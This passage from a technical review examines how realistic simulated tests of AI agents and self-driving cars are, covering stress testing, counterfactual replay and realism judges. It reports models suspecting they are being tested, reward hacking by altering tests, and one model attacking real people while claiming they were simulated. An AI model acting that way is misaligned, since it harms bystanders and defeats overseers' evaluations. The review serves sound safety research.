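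Low failure rates are also hard to interpret. The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attempted the attack in at most 1% of runs, but they suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognizing the test.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates two sources of evaluation awareness: the task itself and the realism of the environment, including the tool results. A better emulator can fix only the environment. In *SayDo*, a benchmark that includes language models controlling a simulated robot arm, Alt (2026) found that models often suspected a test when they met a hazard straight away, so Alt placed one or two routine jobs before each hazardous one. Any awareness that remains has no general correction, because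 its effect differs between models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment that manipulated test awareness directly and found that the size and direction of the change in safety-related behavior varied by model.

A failure in which the agent thought that nothing was real is still some evidence about the agent, though weaker than a failure in which it took the situation to be real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against discarding all such failures because of an incident in July 2026. During one of the institute's evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise, while stating that they were simulated. An agent that behaves dangerously whenever it believes it is in a simulation is also dangerous in deployment if it forms that belief there.

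### Crashes that the car could not avoid

The AST objective takes no account of whether the tested system could have avoided the failure, so the search can succeed by making a pedestrian run into a stopped car. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, tried to fix this, along with the method's habit of finding the same failure again and again. They adapted the crosswalk test from Koren and colleagues. The plain reward was

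- 0 for a collision
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between car and pedestrian) for a run that ended without one
- −M at every earlier step, where M is the disturbance's Mahalanobis distance.

To find crashes that the car had caused, Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. The rules set minimum safe distances, lengthwise and sideways, based on speeds, response times and limits on acceleration and braking. When both distances fall below these minimums, the situation is dangerous and the car must respond properly, for example by braking at least as hard as the rules require.

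Let f be the fraction of time steps at which the car responded improperly. Under the new reward, a collision counts as a failure only if f is above a threshold the tester chooses. For runs without such a collision, f replaces the distance in the penalty. The printed formula deducts more points as f rises, which would push the search away from improper driving. Corso and colleagues treat a high f as evidence that a crash is near, so the sign in the formula is probably a misprint.

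They trained a neural network on each reward, drew 1,000 sequences of disturbances from each network, and kept those that ended in a collision. With the plain reward, the car was not at fault in most of the crashes. In one, the car slowed down and kept straight, and the pedestrian walked into its side as it drove past. With the RSS reward, the car responded improperly at some point in every crash, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one, it failed to stop for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

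These results depend on the rules' settings as well as the driving software. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero because their simulated car reacts instantly. A tester who allowed half a second would excuse some of the same crashes.

To get more variety, Corso and colleagues rewarded failures for being different from earlier ones. Their method divides each path into the same number of segments and takes the center of each segment. The dissimilarity of two paths is the average distance between matching centers. A failure earns γ times its average dissimilarity to the failures already found, where γ is a weight the tester sets. They tried this with two cars and two pedestrians, counted coming too close as a failure, and looked for 25 failures under each reward.

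| What went wrong | Plain reward | Dissimilarity reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pedestrian came too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| The car came too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The two cars came too close to each other | 0 | 6 |

With the plain reward, the search found the same unhelpful failure 25 times, in which the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian moved toward the car. Of the 25 failures found with the dissimilarity reward, ten may point to faults in the driving software, but the pedestrian still caused most of them. Corso and colleagues left combining the two rewards for future work.

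The RSS reward still favors the more likely paths among crashes that the car caused. With a dissimilarity reward, however, a new but improbable crash can outscore a likely one if γ is large enough, so the result may not be the most likely failure.

### Searching for a way out

AI agents have no agreed rules of conduct, so a tester would have to write the equivalent of RSS for each kind of work. A more general approach is to check whether any action by the agent would have avoided the harm. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) presents STRIVE, a system that does this for cars.

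STRIVE starts from an eight-second scene of real traffic. A neural network trained on recorded traffic represents each vehicle's next six seconds as a list of 32 numbers and assigns a probability density to each possible list. An optimization adjusts the other vehicles' lists until one vehicle hits the tested car, while penalizing improbable driving. The penalty is lighter for whichever vehicle is closest to a collision. Rempe and colleagues needed the lighter penalty because the traffic data contained no collisions, but it leaves the attacking vehicle the least constrained to drive normally.

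A second optimization then keeps the other vehicles on their paths and searches for a plausible path that would have kept the tested car safe. If it finds none, STRIVE discards the scenario. Against a simple rule-based driving program, STRIVE caused collisions in 27.4% of scenes, compared with 1.2% before the changes, and it found a safe path for the tested car in 86.8% of these collisions. In a test on 33 scenes, letting all the vehicles attack at once, instead of concentrating the attack on one, cut the share of crashes with a safe path from 84.8% to 57.6%. An emulator that makes everything go wrong at once probably also creates unavoidable failures.

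Rempe and colleagues measured the value of the learned traffic model by comparing their method with a baseline that lacks it, using 139 scenes in which both methods caused a crash. The baseline controls a single attacking vehicle through a basic physical model of steering and acceleration, with a penalty for harsh maneuvers. The tested car just replayed a recorded drive.

| | Baseline | STRIVE |
| --- | --- | --- |
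| Attacker's average acceleration (m/s²) | 2.00 | 0.98 |
| Attackers that left the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Distance from the most similar real drive | 0.97 m | 0.72 m |
| Crashes with a way out | 73.4% | 83.5% |

The learned model reduced the number of unavoidable crashes from 37 to 23 and made the attackers' driving more normal. The comparison may slightly favor STRIVE, because the search for ways to avoid a crash uses the same traffic model that STRIVE used to create its crashes.

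The search can also miss a way to avoid the collision. Rempe and colleagues tried many settings of the rule-based program on the crashes that STRIVE had labeled unavoidable, and on average 11.8% of the settings avoided the collision, compared with 29.8% for crashes labeled avoidable. The labels are therefore informative, but a crash labeled unavoidable may still be avoidable.

Hindsight causes the opposite error. The optimization is given the whole future, so its solution can start evading before there is any sign of an attack. In one case, it avoided a crash in a roundabout by staying out of the roundabout entirely.

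### Replaying the run with a more careful action

The same idea applies to agents. The tester restores the simulated world to the moment before the delete, keeps the disturbances fixed, and substitutes a more careful action, such as exporting the attached records to separate storage before deleting the duplicates. If the harm disappears, the agent could have avoided it.

The run is also worth replaying without any delete, because avoiding a harm is different from not causing it. In the invented case, the three versions would end as follows.

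| Fixed events | Delete | Export, then delete | No delete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes cascade, the backup has failed, nobody notices | Invoices lost | Invoices kept | Invoices kept |
| Hardware breakdown destroys the database and the backup | Invoices lost | Invoices kept | Invoices lost |
| Fires destroy every site, including the one with the export | Invoices lost | Invoices lost | Invoices lost |

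Only the first row is evidence against the deletion. In the second, an export would have saved the invoices, but the company would have lost them even if the agent had done nothing. The third row is not evidence about the agent.

Refusing to act would avoid most harms caused by agents, just as staying out of the roundabout avoids the crash. A fair alternative should therefore still complete the task. It must also be something the agent can do. In most of STRIVE's head-on crashes, the rule-based program crashed under every setting because it could not change lanes. Similarly, an agent with no export tool cannot export anything as a precaution, so the developer who chose its tools is responsible for the omission.

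*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) provides much of what such a test needs. Its agents handle refunds, recalls and inventory in a simulated back office that runs as ordinary code. To restore an earlier moment, the system repeats every recorded action and checks that each result is identical. It then substitutes one action and lets the same agent continue from there five times. As a placebo, it also repeats the original action and lets the agent continue five times. The score is the success rate after the substitution minus the success rate after the placebo, so the new action gets no credit for recoveries that would have happened anyway.

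Thirteen leading models each read 62 failed runs and proposed one replacement action for each run. The best model's proposals raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. So even a strong model's opinion that a different action would have helped is unreliable until someone tries that action. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that several methods define the cause of a failure as the step whose correction would change the outcome, but have a model guess that step from the transcript. Every model failed to repair the same 5 runs, but this doesn't prove that those failures were unavoidable, since each model had only one attempt per run.

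The simulated back office has no random faults, so nothing needs to be held fixed between runs. A language-model emulator is harder to control. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that rerunning an agent from an earlier step also changes every later random choice, and that reusing the same randomness is hard once two conversations have diverged.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) offers a partial solution. A model can choose each token by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. Reusing those numbers after the input changes keeps the new text close to the old. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes how to infer plausible numbers from the tokens in the original run if nobody saved them. But the tester needs to preserve events, and this method only preserves the random numbers used to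 choose individual tokens. After an export, the twelfth token of the next tool result may be unrelated to the twelfth token of the original one.

It is simpler to fix the hidden facts before the run and use the same list for every version. The list should contain only facts that the agent's action doesn't influence. In the PocketOS incident, the delete reportedly destroyed the backups too. A tester who treated the backups as lost even in the version without the delete would wrongly conclude that the loss was unavoidable. The list should also leave out other people's exact replies, because a colleague who hears about an export will respond differently from one who doesn't.

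The emulator should also stop steering once the versions split, so it can't add a new obstacle for the export. If repeating the original delete without steering no longer leads to a loss, the later steering caused the harm.

### Does it matter what the agent could have known?

Corso and colleagues considered the car clearly to blame for the RSS crash in which it failed to stop, but sensor errors caused that failure, and the search controlled those errors. An agent can be in the same position. Suppose it checks the backup, the tool wrongly reports that the backup is sound, and the agent deletes the records. The replay test counts the loss as avoidable because an export would have saved the invoices.

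There is a good case for excusing this agent, because it took a sensible precaution and had no sign of trouble. If training punishes it as severely as an agent that never checked, it has no incentive to check, and it may learn to refuse all deletions. Overcaution is also a problem. Alt included harmless versions of the hazardous robot tasks, and the safest models showed signs of being too cautious on them.

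The case against excusing an agent for what it didn't know is that the company loses its invoices either way. Tools do report false successes, and an export is valuable because it protects against faults the agent can't see. Excusing ignorance could also reward agents for not checking whether the backup worked.

That last objection applies only if we judge the agent by what it actually knew. It is better to reward or punish an agent based on what it could have found out with the calls available to it. Under this standard, the agent that never checked is at fault, but the agent that received a false report is at fault only if it could easily have consulted a second source. A company deciding whether to deploy the agent together with its tools should count both losses, because its customers would suffer both.

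A tester can also supply the missing fact and run the agent again to check whether ignorance explains the failure. In SayDo, the models already had the information they needed, since the clue to the hazard was always in their input, and in 73% of unsafe episodes the model flagged the hazard before acting.

Järviniemi and colleagues did something similar with the Mythos 5 incident. The model had given poor reasons for believing that its target was simulated. For example, it inferred that the person maintaining the software was an AI agent from an instruction file for AI coding assistants, although human developers use such files too. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of the model's earlier work, indicating that the person was real and uninvolved. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked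 in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, provided the summary contained enough of the same information.

These reruns were also simulated, so the model may have made some of the attacks because it correctly suspected that nothing was real. But it kept attacking after it had the facts, so ignorance can't explain those attacks. In the database case, the tester would tell the agent, in one added line of context, that last night's backup failed. If the agent then exports the invoices before deleting them, its original mistake was failing to check the backup. If it deletes them without exporting them, knowing about the failed backup would not have prevented the original loss.

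## How is the plausibility of a simulated outcome checked?

Replaying a run with a more careful action shows whether the agent could have avoided the harm, but not whether a real company would ever face the same events. Testers can check that in several ways, which vary widely in effort. A program can test every run for contradictions with almost no effort, while repeating a single driving failure on a test track can take eight people half a day for setup alone.

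### Three questions behind a realism score

Judging realism can combine three questions: whether the real tool would return this result, whether the situation is likely, and whether the transcript looks like a test. These questions often have different answers in the database cleanup.

| Simulated event | Would the real tool return it? | Is it likely? | Does it look like a test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
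| A deleted customer is still there in the next query | No, unless the tool reads from a delayed copy | No | Perhaps |
| The restore fails because fires have destroyed all three data centers | Possibly | No | Yes |
| The restore fails because last night's backup did not complete | Yes | Fairly, at 1 in 50 | No |
| The agent's first search turns up an administrator's password in a text file | Yes | Fairly, since people do this | Yes |

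A single score out of 10 doesn't show which answer lowered it, and each problem has a different remedy. If the tool result is wrong, the emulator needs improving. If the situation is unlikely, the failure should count for less. If the situation looks like a test, the scenario needs rewriting.

Genuine tool results are not enough to make a transcript look real. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as real use or evaluation. It classified only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as evaluations, but every run of SWE-Bench, even though agents in that benchmark work on code from real software projects. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions.

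### Rules, programs and recorded results

Simple rules catch results that contradict earlier ones. In the database case, a program could check that deleted customers stay deleted, that the invoice count falls by the number the delete reported, and that every reply uses the real tool's format. These rules would catch an emulator that brings back 40 deleted duplicates, but not one that invents a failed backup and reports it consistently.

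A tester who has the tool's code can run it and compare the emulator's reply with the correct one, as Liu and colleagues did in EnvSimBench. An exact comparison can be too strict. On calls that should have returned an error, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted the state correctly every time but matched only 15% of the replies, because it left out the structured wrapper around the error message. The tester can ignore the wrapper if only the content matters, but it matters in a test of planted instructions because Mou and colleagues found that such attacks work much better in free text.

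When a tool's code is private, testers can compare the emulator with recordings of the real tool. *MCP-Persona* checked its simulated versions of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark against 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. Before each comparison, it rebuilt the state that existed at the time of the real call. Otherwise, a missing user, for example, could have caused an error that looked like a fault in the simulator's logic.

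Recordings can also supply the results themselves. *Firefly* (2026) stores real outputs from online services and returns the stored output when the agent makes the same call. For a slightly different call, a language model writes a reply based on similar recordings, and an unfamiliar call gets an error. Of the replies that reached the agent, 78.9% were exact copies of real outputs. This works well for tools that only read data. But in the database case, a stored customer list would still include the customers the agent had just deleted, and ordinary recordings might not include any failed restores.

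Emulators can also err more often in one direction. In *SynthTools*, where a model judge checked the simulator's replies, 58.3% of the mistakes were errors that the simulator had invented for valid calls. Such a mistake could turn a routine restore into a permanent loss. *Gecko* (2026) measured how much simulated results affect the verdict on a whole task. A model judge mistook 3.3% of successful runs for failures with real tools and 8.7% with simulated tools. It recognized 87.5% of failed runs in both cases.

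### Model judges

Most agent tests use a language model to judge whether a colleague's email or a company's backup policy is believable, because rules and recordings can't be used to check this. Petri's judge scores how plausible the scenario looks and whether the auditor ran a valid test. Meridian Labs advises checking these scores before trusting any score for the target's behavior.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds a second model, the realism classifier, which checks each step the auditor proposes during the run. If the classifier rates a step as too implausible, the step goes back to the auditor for rewriting before the target receives it. In the database case, the classifier might reject the fires at three data centers, and the auditor would then have to supply a more ordinary reason for the failed restore.

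Anthropic tested the classifier with 10 target models, two auditors and three judges. It also revised the scenario descriptions by hand, for example by adding background details so the auditor had less to invent. The table shows how much each change reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models, measured by how often they said they suspected a test.

| Change | Median relative drop in evaluation awareness |
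| --- | --- |
| Revised scenarios only | 21.7% |
| Realism classifier only | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

These drops are relative, so if a model had voiced suspicion in 10% of audits, the classifier alone would have cut that to about 6%. Anthropic expects unspoken suspicion to fall too, but has no firm evidence of how much. The experiment also doesn't show whether the remaining tool results were more accurate or the remaining situations more likely, because it only measured whether the transcripts looked like tests to the target.

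The classifier is meant to remove only avoidable causes of suspicion, such as inconsistent tool results or an obviously planted temptation. Others have to stay, because a scenario about leaking secrets must give the agent access to secrets, even if that makes the agent wary. Anthropic says the boundary is not always clear. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* explains that suspicion caused by the task can be acceptable, because if the test uses the same mix of tasks as real deployment, those tasks would raise about as much suspicion in deployment. The institute collected transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code, a coding agent, to help separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of the simulated environment.

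How reliable are the judges? Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, had three models, GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3, score the same Petri audits of coding agents. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

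| Behavior tested | Agreement on the behavior | Agreement on scenario realism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful compliance | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Reward hacking (faking success on a coding task) | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Sycophancy | 0.75 | −0.04 |

Slater and colleagues attribute the low figures for realism to the narrow range of the scores, not to real disagreement. Suppose two judges each give half the transcripts an 8 and the other half a 9, with no relation between their choices. Their scores never differ by more than a point, yet alpha is about 0, because randomly shuffled scores would differ about as much.

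The data partly support this explanation. The average realism score for each combination of auditor, target and test condition was between 6.25 and 8.75 out of 10. Scores varied most in the reward-hacking audits, where GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also agreed most on how to rank the transcripts. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.21 and 0.24 for the other two behaviors. But MiniMax M2.5's rankings of the reward-hacking audits had correlations of only about 0.3 with theirs, so some of the disagreement was probably real.

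Whatever the cause, a tester can't use scores of about 8 for nearly everything to discard implausible failures, even if all the judges agree. Higher agreement would not prove the judges right either, since models can share the same misconception about how a backup tool works, and Slater and colleagues had no human ratings to compare with.

### Comparison with real transcripts

Another approach is to show the judge a test transcript beside one from real deployment and ask which is more realistic. The tester repeats this with many real transcripts and reports how often the judge picks the test transcript, which is called the realism win rate. If the judge cannot tell test and real transcripts apart, the rate should be about 50%.

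Ordinary Petri audits score far lower. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. Each model judged audits of itself, so the differences may reflect how well the models spot tests as much as how realistic the audits were.

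The win rate also overstates how easily a target would notice a test during a run, because the judge sees a real transcript beside the test and knows to compare them. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that the ability to tell the two apart is probably close to an upper bound on evaluation awareness. The rate at which models mention a test unprompted gives a lower bound.

In August 2026, Menon published a study on the forum LessWrong showing that the win rate depends on the order in which the transcripts are presented. Menon generated ten Petri transcripts, five about resisting shutdown and five about tampering with monitoring, and compared each with ten real conversations about technical work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 judged every pair in both orders, and both favored whichever transcript came second. Moving the generated transcript from first to second place raised its win rate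 by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and by 7 to 9 with Opus 4.5.

A bias this large can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a judge picks the test transcript as more realistic 40% of the time on average, and the position effect is 40 points. A tester who always puts the test transcript first will report 20%. One who always puts it second will report 60% and might conclude that test transcripts look more realistic than real ones. Showing each pair in both orders, as Menon recommends, removes the bias from the average, but individual verdicts will still depend on the order.

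Menon also had the judges rate each transcript separately, from 0 for definitely synthetic to 10 for definitely real. Every real transcript had a higher average rating than every test transcript, which implies a 0% win rate for the test transcripts. In direct comparisons, even with the order balanced, they won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. Part of the gap may arise because converting ratings to win rates counts any difference in averages as a certain win, while a single comparison is noisy. But the ratings were far apart, so Sonnet 4.5 seems to become less certain when it compares two transcripts directly.

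The wording of the question matters too. Slater and colleagues' judges mostly gave Petri transcripts 7 to 9 out of 10 for realism, while Menon's judges found theirs clearly unrealistic. The two studies used different auditors, judges and scenarios, but the questions also differed. Petri's judge rates how plausible the setup looks, whereas Menon asked whether the transcript was real or synthetic, and a transcript with a plausible setup can still be obviously synthetic.

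Even 50% is not always the right target. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off real coding sessions partway, had an auditor simulate the next few exchanges, and compared the results with 30 other real sessions.

| Transcripts | Realism win rate |
| --- | --- |
| The original real sessions | 43% |
| The same sessions with a simulated continuation | 42% |
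| Audits simulated from the start | 29% |

Because the original sessions are entirely real, a perfect simulation of them should also score 43% with this judge. The comparison covers only ten original sessions. Cutting the transcripts to equal lengths made almost no difference, with rates of 45% for the originals and 44% for the continuations.

In any search for failures, if the agent misbehaves in every test transcript and in none of the real ones, the judge can identify the tests by the misbehavior. To prevent this, Lim and Neo included 10 real sessions with known misbehavior among the 30. A tester checking the failed backup this way would also need real transcripts in which a backup had failed. Otherwise the judge might reject the simulated run just because something went wrong.

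The 42% is weaker evidence of realism than it looks, because the judge read the real opening of each audited session along with the simulated continuation. Differences between the original sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in win rates. The result shows that a real session still seems realistic with a few simulated exchanges added, but a judge who saw only the simulated part might have spotted it.

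Williams and colleagues used a stricter comparison. They gave their judge, GPT-5.4, the real opening of a coding session by an OpenAI employee and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated. With a basic tool simulator, the judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5% when the simulator could also consult the original session, the code as it had been at the time, earlier tool results and read-only versions of live services. During development, they alternated between improving the simulator's prompt and the judge's, so the simulator wasn't simply tuned to fool a weak judge.

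None of these comparisons can show that rare events happen at the right rate. If real backups fail 1 time in 50, an emulator whose backups never fail will still look like the real tool in 49 cases out of 50.

### Human reviewers

People can check model judges against human labels. Ahlqvist and colleagues labelled 65 transcripts by hand before choosing a judge for evaluation awareness. A judge that scored only this quality matched their labels better than Petri's standard judge, which scores all its qualities in a single reply. Slater and colleagues' realism scores came from Petri's judges, so scoring realism separately might improve them too, although nobody seems to have tested this.

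Reviewers can also assess the simulation directly. For *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test in which agents can ask a simulated user for help, reviewers read 312 of the user's replies and judged whether a person with the same information would have answered similarly. They found 4 incorrect replies, or 1.3%. Even at that rate, about 12% of runs with ten replies would contain at least one error, if errors are independent (1 − 0.987¹⁰ ≈ 0.12).

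Different plausibility checks need different reviewers. Anyone can notice that a simulated colleague has forgotten what they wrote an hour ago, but it takes a database administrator to know whether a particular backup tool reports a checksum mismatch or fails silently. Neither reviewer is well placed to judge whether a language model would treat the situation as a possible test, because models and people may respond to different clues.

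### Repeating the failure in the real world

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested simulated failures on a real self-driving car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They first built a detailed digital copy of a test track in California. In their scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping and how long the pause lasted. A run counted as unsafe if the centers of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 meters of each other.

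About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues chose seven of them to repeat on a track with a real car and a dummy on a motorized platform. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but close to unsafe tests, and two had been comfortably safe.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Same result on the track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
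| Safe | 15 | 14 (93.3%) |

One of the five unsafe runs ended in a collision with the dummy. The simulation was useful for choosing tests, because 25 randomly chosen track runs would produce an average of only 0.5 unsafe runs if the real car failed as rarely as the simulated one.

The 62.5% is a weaker estimate than it seems, because the eight runs repeated only two test cases. One was unsafe in two of four runs and the other in three of four. Both failures could therefore happen on the track, but neither happened every time. At a 62.5% failure rate, a tester who ran such a case twice would see no failure about 14% of the time (0.375²). Fremont and colleagues also left out a group of simulated failures that their equipment could not easily reproduce, and those might have transferred less well to the track.

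Only one track run was unsafe among the cases that were safe in simulation, and it came from a test close to the unsafe ones. The car had stayed 5.85 meters from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 meters in that run. Results also varied between repeats of the same test, with the minimum distance in one case ranging from 3.4 to 14.4 meters. Some of this variation came from the equipment, since somebody had to start the pedestrian dummy by hand when a timer ran out, but the driving software also behaved differently in identical simulations.

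Two runs of the same case could fail for different reasons. In the collision, the car failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another unsafe run, it detected the pedestrian but kept switching between giving way and going ahead. A tester who reproduces a failure should therefore check that it has the same cause. Otherwise, a fix for the simulated fault might leave the real one in place.

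Each track run took 10 to 15 minutes, on top of the half day of setup. Reproducing an agent's failure should usually take less time, because a company can copy its software. In the database case, a tester could load a copy of the database, with its real deletion rules, onto a separate server. The tester could then repeat the recorded tool calls to check whether the delete cascades to 2,100 invoices, and let the agent attempt the task again to see whether it still chooses to delete. The tester would need the company's logs to find out how often backups fail.

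Agent researchers seldom report agreement figures like those of Fremont and colleagues. According to *LITMUS* (2026), most safety benchmarks for agents stay within simulated environments. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* proposes, as future work, limited trials in real workplaces where a person approves any action that could do damage. Outside safety testing, *EmbedGym* (2026) has coding agents write software for small devices using a simulator, then repeats a sample of both the passes and the failures on physical circuit boards.

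Some testers reduce the need for reproduction by using real tools. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* gives agents real files, databases and shell commands, and inserts faults between the agent and the tools, because real error messages differ from invented ones. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records an agent's run with its real tools, then repeats the run with one reply altered by one of 12 types of fault. The agent receives recorded replies as long as its calls match the original run, and new replies from the real tools once they differ. Only the inserted fault is artificial, so only the fault needs a plausibility check. But an agent that reacts badly can do real damage, so a test involving deletion would still need a copy of the database.

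A developer can also compare predicted failure rates with actual rates after release. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and measured how often it misbehaved in each of 20 ways. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated closely (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool to do sums while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. The main cause was a mismatch between the test environment and the real one. Without it, their largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so small inaccuracies in an environment can badly distort the rate of a particular failure.

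### What is left after filtering

Suppose a tester simulates 2,000 runs of agents cleaning up databases. In 4% of the runs, an implausible event causes harm, and in another 6%, the agent causes harm in a plausible situation. A reviewer who sampled from all the runs would find little wrong with the emulator. But a search for harmful runs would return 200 failures, and 80 of them (40%) would be implausible. Testers should therefore measure plausibility among the failures they intend to report, because a search for harm also picks up the emulator's harmful mistakes.

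Now suppose a check removes 80% of the implausible failures and wrongly removes 10% of the plausible ones.

| | Flagged | Removed | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Implausible | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| Plausible | 120 | 12 | 108 |
| Total | 200 | 76 | 124 |

After the check, 108 of the 124 remaining failures are plausible (87%), up from 60% before it. If a less careful search produced 200 failures of which 160 were implausible, the same check would keep 68, and only 36 of those (53%) would be plausible. A tester therefore can't report the 87% without knowing the check's two error rates and roughly how many failures were implausible before the check, which requires experts to label a sample.

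A second check with the same error rates would raise the share from 87% to about 97%, but only if the two checks made unrelated mistakes. Two language models that make the same error about how a backup tool works will let through the same false failures. A rule-based check followed by an administrator's review is more likely to come close to 97%.

The 12 plausible failures that the check removed may be among the most valuable, because a judge is most likely to reject unfamiliar events. Before the PocketOS incident, a reviewer might well have dismissed a simulated run in which one call destroyed both a company's database and its backups. It is worth having an expert review the most severe rejected failures before discarding them.

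## Does a more realistic test find different failures?

A plausibility check discards unrealistic failures after the search. Testers can also make the test itself more realistic, and several experiments from 2026 measured how this changes the failures found.

Suppose that in a crude test of the database cleanup, the user demands that the agent delete the duplicates within two minutes and skip all checks. The agent obeys, and the company loses its invoices. In a more realistic version, the user files an ordinary ticket, and the agent checks the backup first. The first failure may have been a false alarm caused by the absurd scenario. But real users sometimes apply that kind of pressure, so the more realistic version may have removed the rare case the tester was looking for.

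### Real codebases and reward hacking

Petri's auditor normally invents the whole setting. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave it a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, the target and the realism judge. In each of five scenarios, the target had to fix a real bug, but one of the checks was impossible to pass and the user had asked the target not to change the tests. The study counted changing them as reward hacking.

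With the real materials, the realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, averaged over 50 audits. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. It rose slightly when the target was the older Sonnet 3.7, with a wide margin of error.

Slater and colleagues got a different result when they gave the auditor one real codebase, a tool that checks database scripts for security problems. Two auditors each tested two targets, with 20 audits for each auditor-target pair in each condition. Three judges scored reward hacking from 1 to 10.

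| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Real codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

The codebase lowered the scores sharply when Grok 4.5 was the auditor. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the scores were already near the minimum and could not fall much further. The two combinations with a large drop were also the only two in which the codebase clearly raised the judges' realism ratings, by 1.2 and 1.5 points. The codebase had no consistent effect on the other two behaviors in the study, harmful compliance and sycophancy.

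The last column shows how much the scores can change for reasons unrelated to realism. There, the auditor could read transcripts of the target attempting a benchmark of impossible coding tasks. Reward hacking rose in all four combinations, while realism barely changed. Most of the rise remained when Slater and colleagues supplied only the benchmark's abstract, so the auditor seems to have learned from one paragraph how to design a better test for reward hacking. The low scores in GPT-5.6 Sol's plain audits therefore reflected weak tests more than good behavior by the targets.

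### Why the two results disagree

Slater and colleagues also reran Kissane and colleagues' five scenarios, using the same library of materials, on their own four combinations of models. The real materials lowered reward hacking on the 10-point scale in three of the four combinations, so the choice of scenario doesn't explain the disagreement. When they graded the same audits with Kissane and colleagues' yes-or-no question, the differences were in the same direction but were not significant.

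Detecting a change with a yes-or-no grade takes many more audits. A fall from 10 hacks to 5 would not be statistically significant with 20 audits per condition, nor would a fall from 25 to 16 with the 50 that Kissane and colleagues ran. Their result therefore doesn't rule out a substantial drop in hacks.

Their grader also does not count any hack that follows pressure or permission from the user. In one scenario they examined closely, the realism judge cited artificial pressure less often when the auditor had real materials. If the auditor did apply less pressure, the grader would have excluded fewer hacks, which could have hidden a fall in the total number of hacks. Slater and colleagues' definition of reward hacking has no exception for pressure or permission.

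The remaining difference between the two experiments is the models they tested. Sonnet 4.5 may respond less to realism than Grok 4.5 does, but neither group reports scores for Sonnet 4.5 on the 10-point scale. A real codebase probably reduces reward hacking in some audits, and the earlier experiment was too coarse to show it.

The cause of the drop is less clear. Slater and colleagues suggest that a codebase may restrict the auditor to less effective scenarios, or that the target may take fewer shortcuts in a realistic project. Their rerun gives some reason to suspect the auditor. They used a version of the library without impossible tests, so the auditor had to add them itself. If it added them badly, an honest fix would have worked and the target would have had no reason to cheat.

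### Letting the target criticize its own test

Ahlqvist and colleagues developed critique refinement, a method that improves each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it.

1. The auditor drafts four versions of its next message or tool result.
2. A second copy of the target model reads each draft and explains what makes it look like a test.
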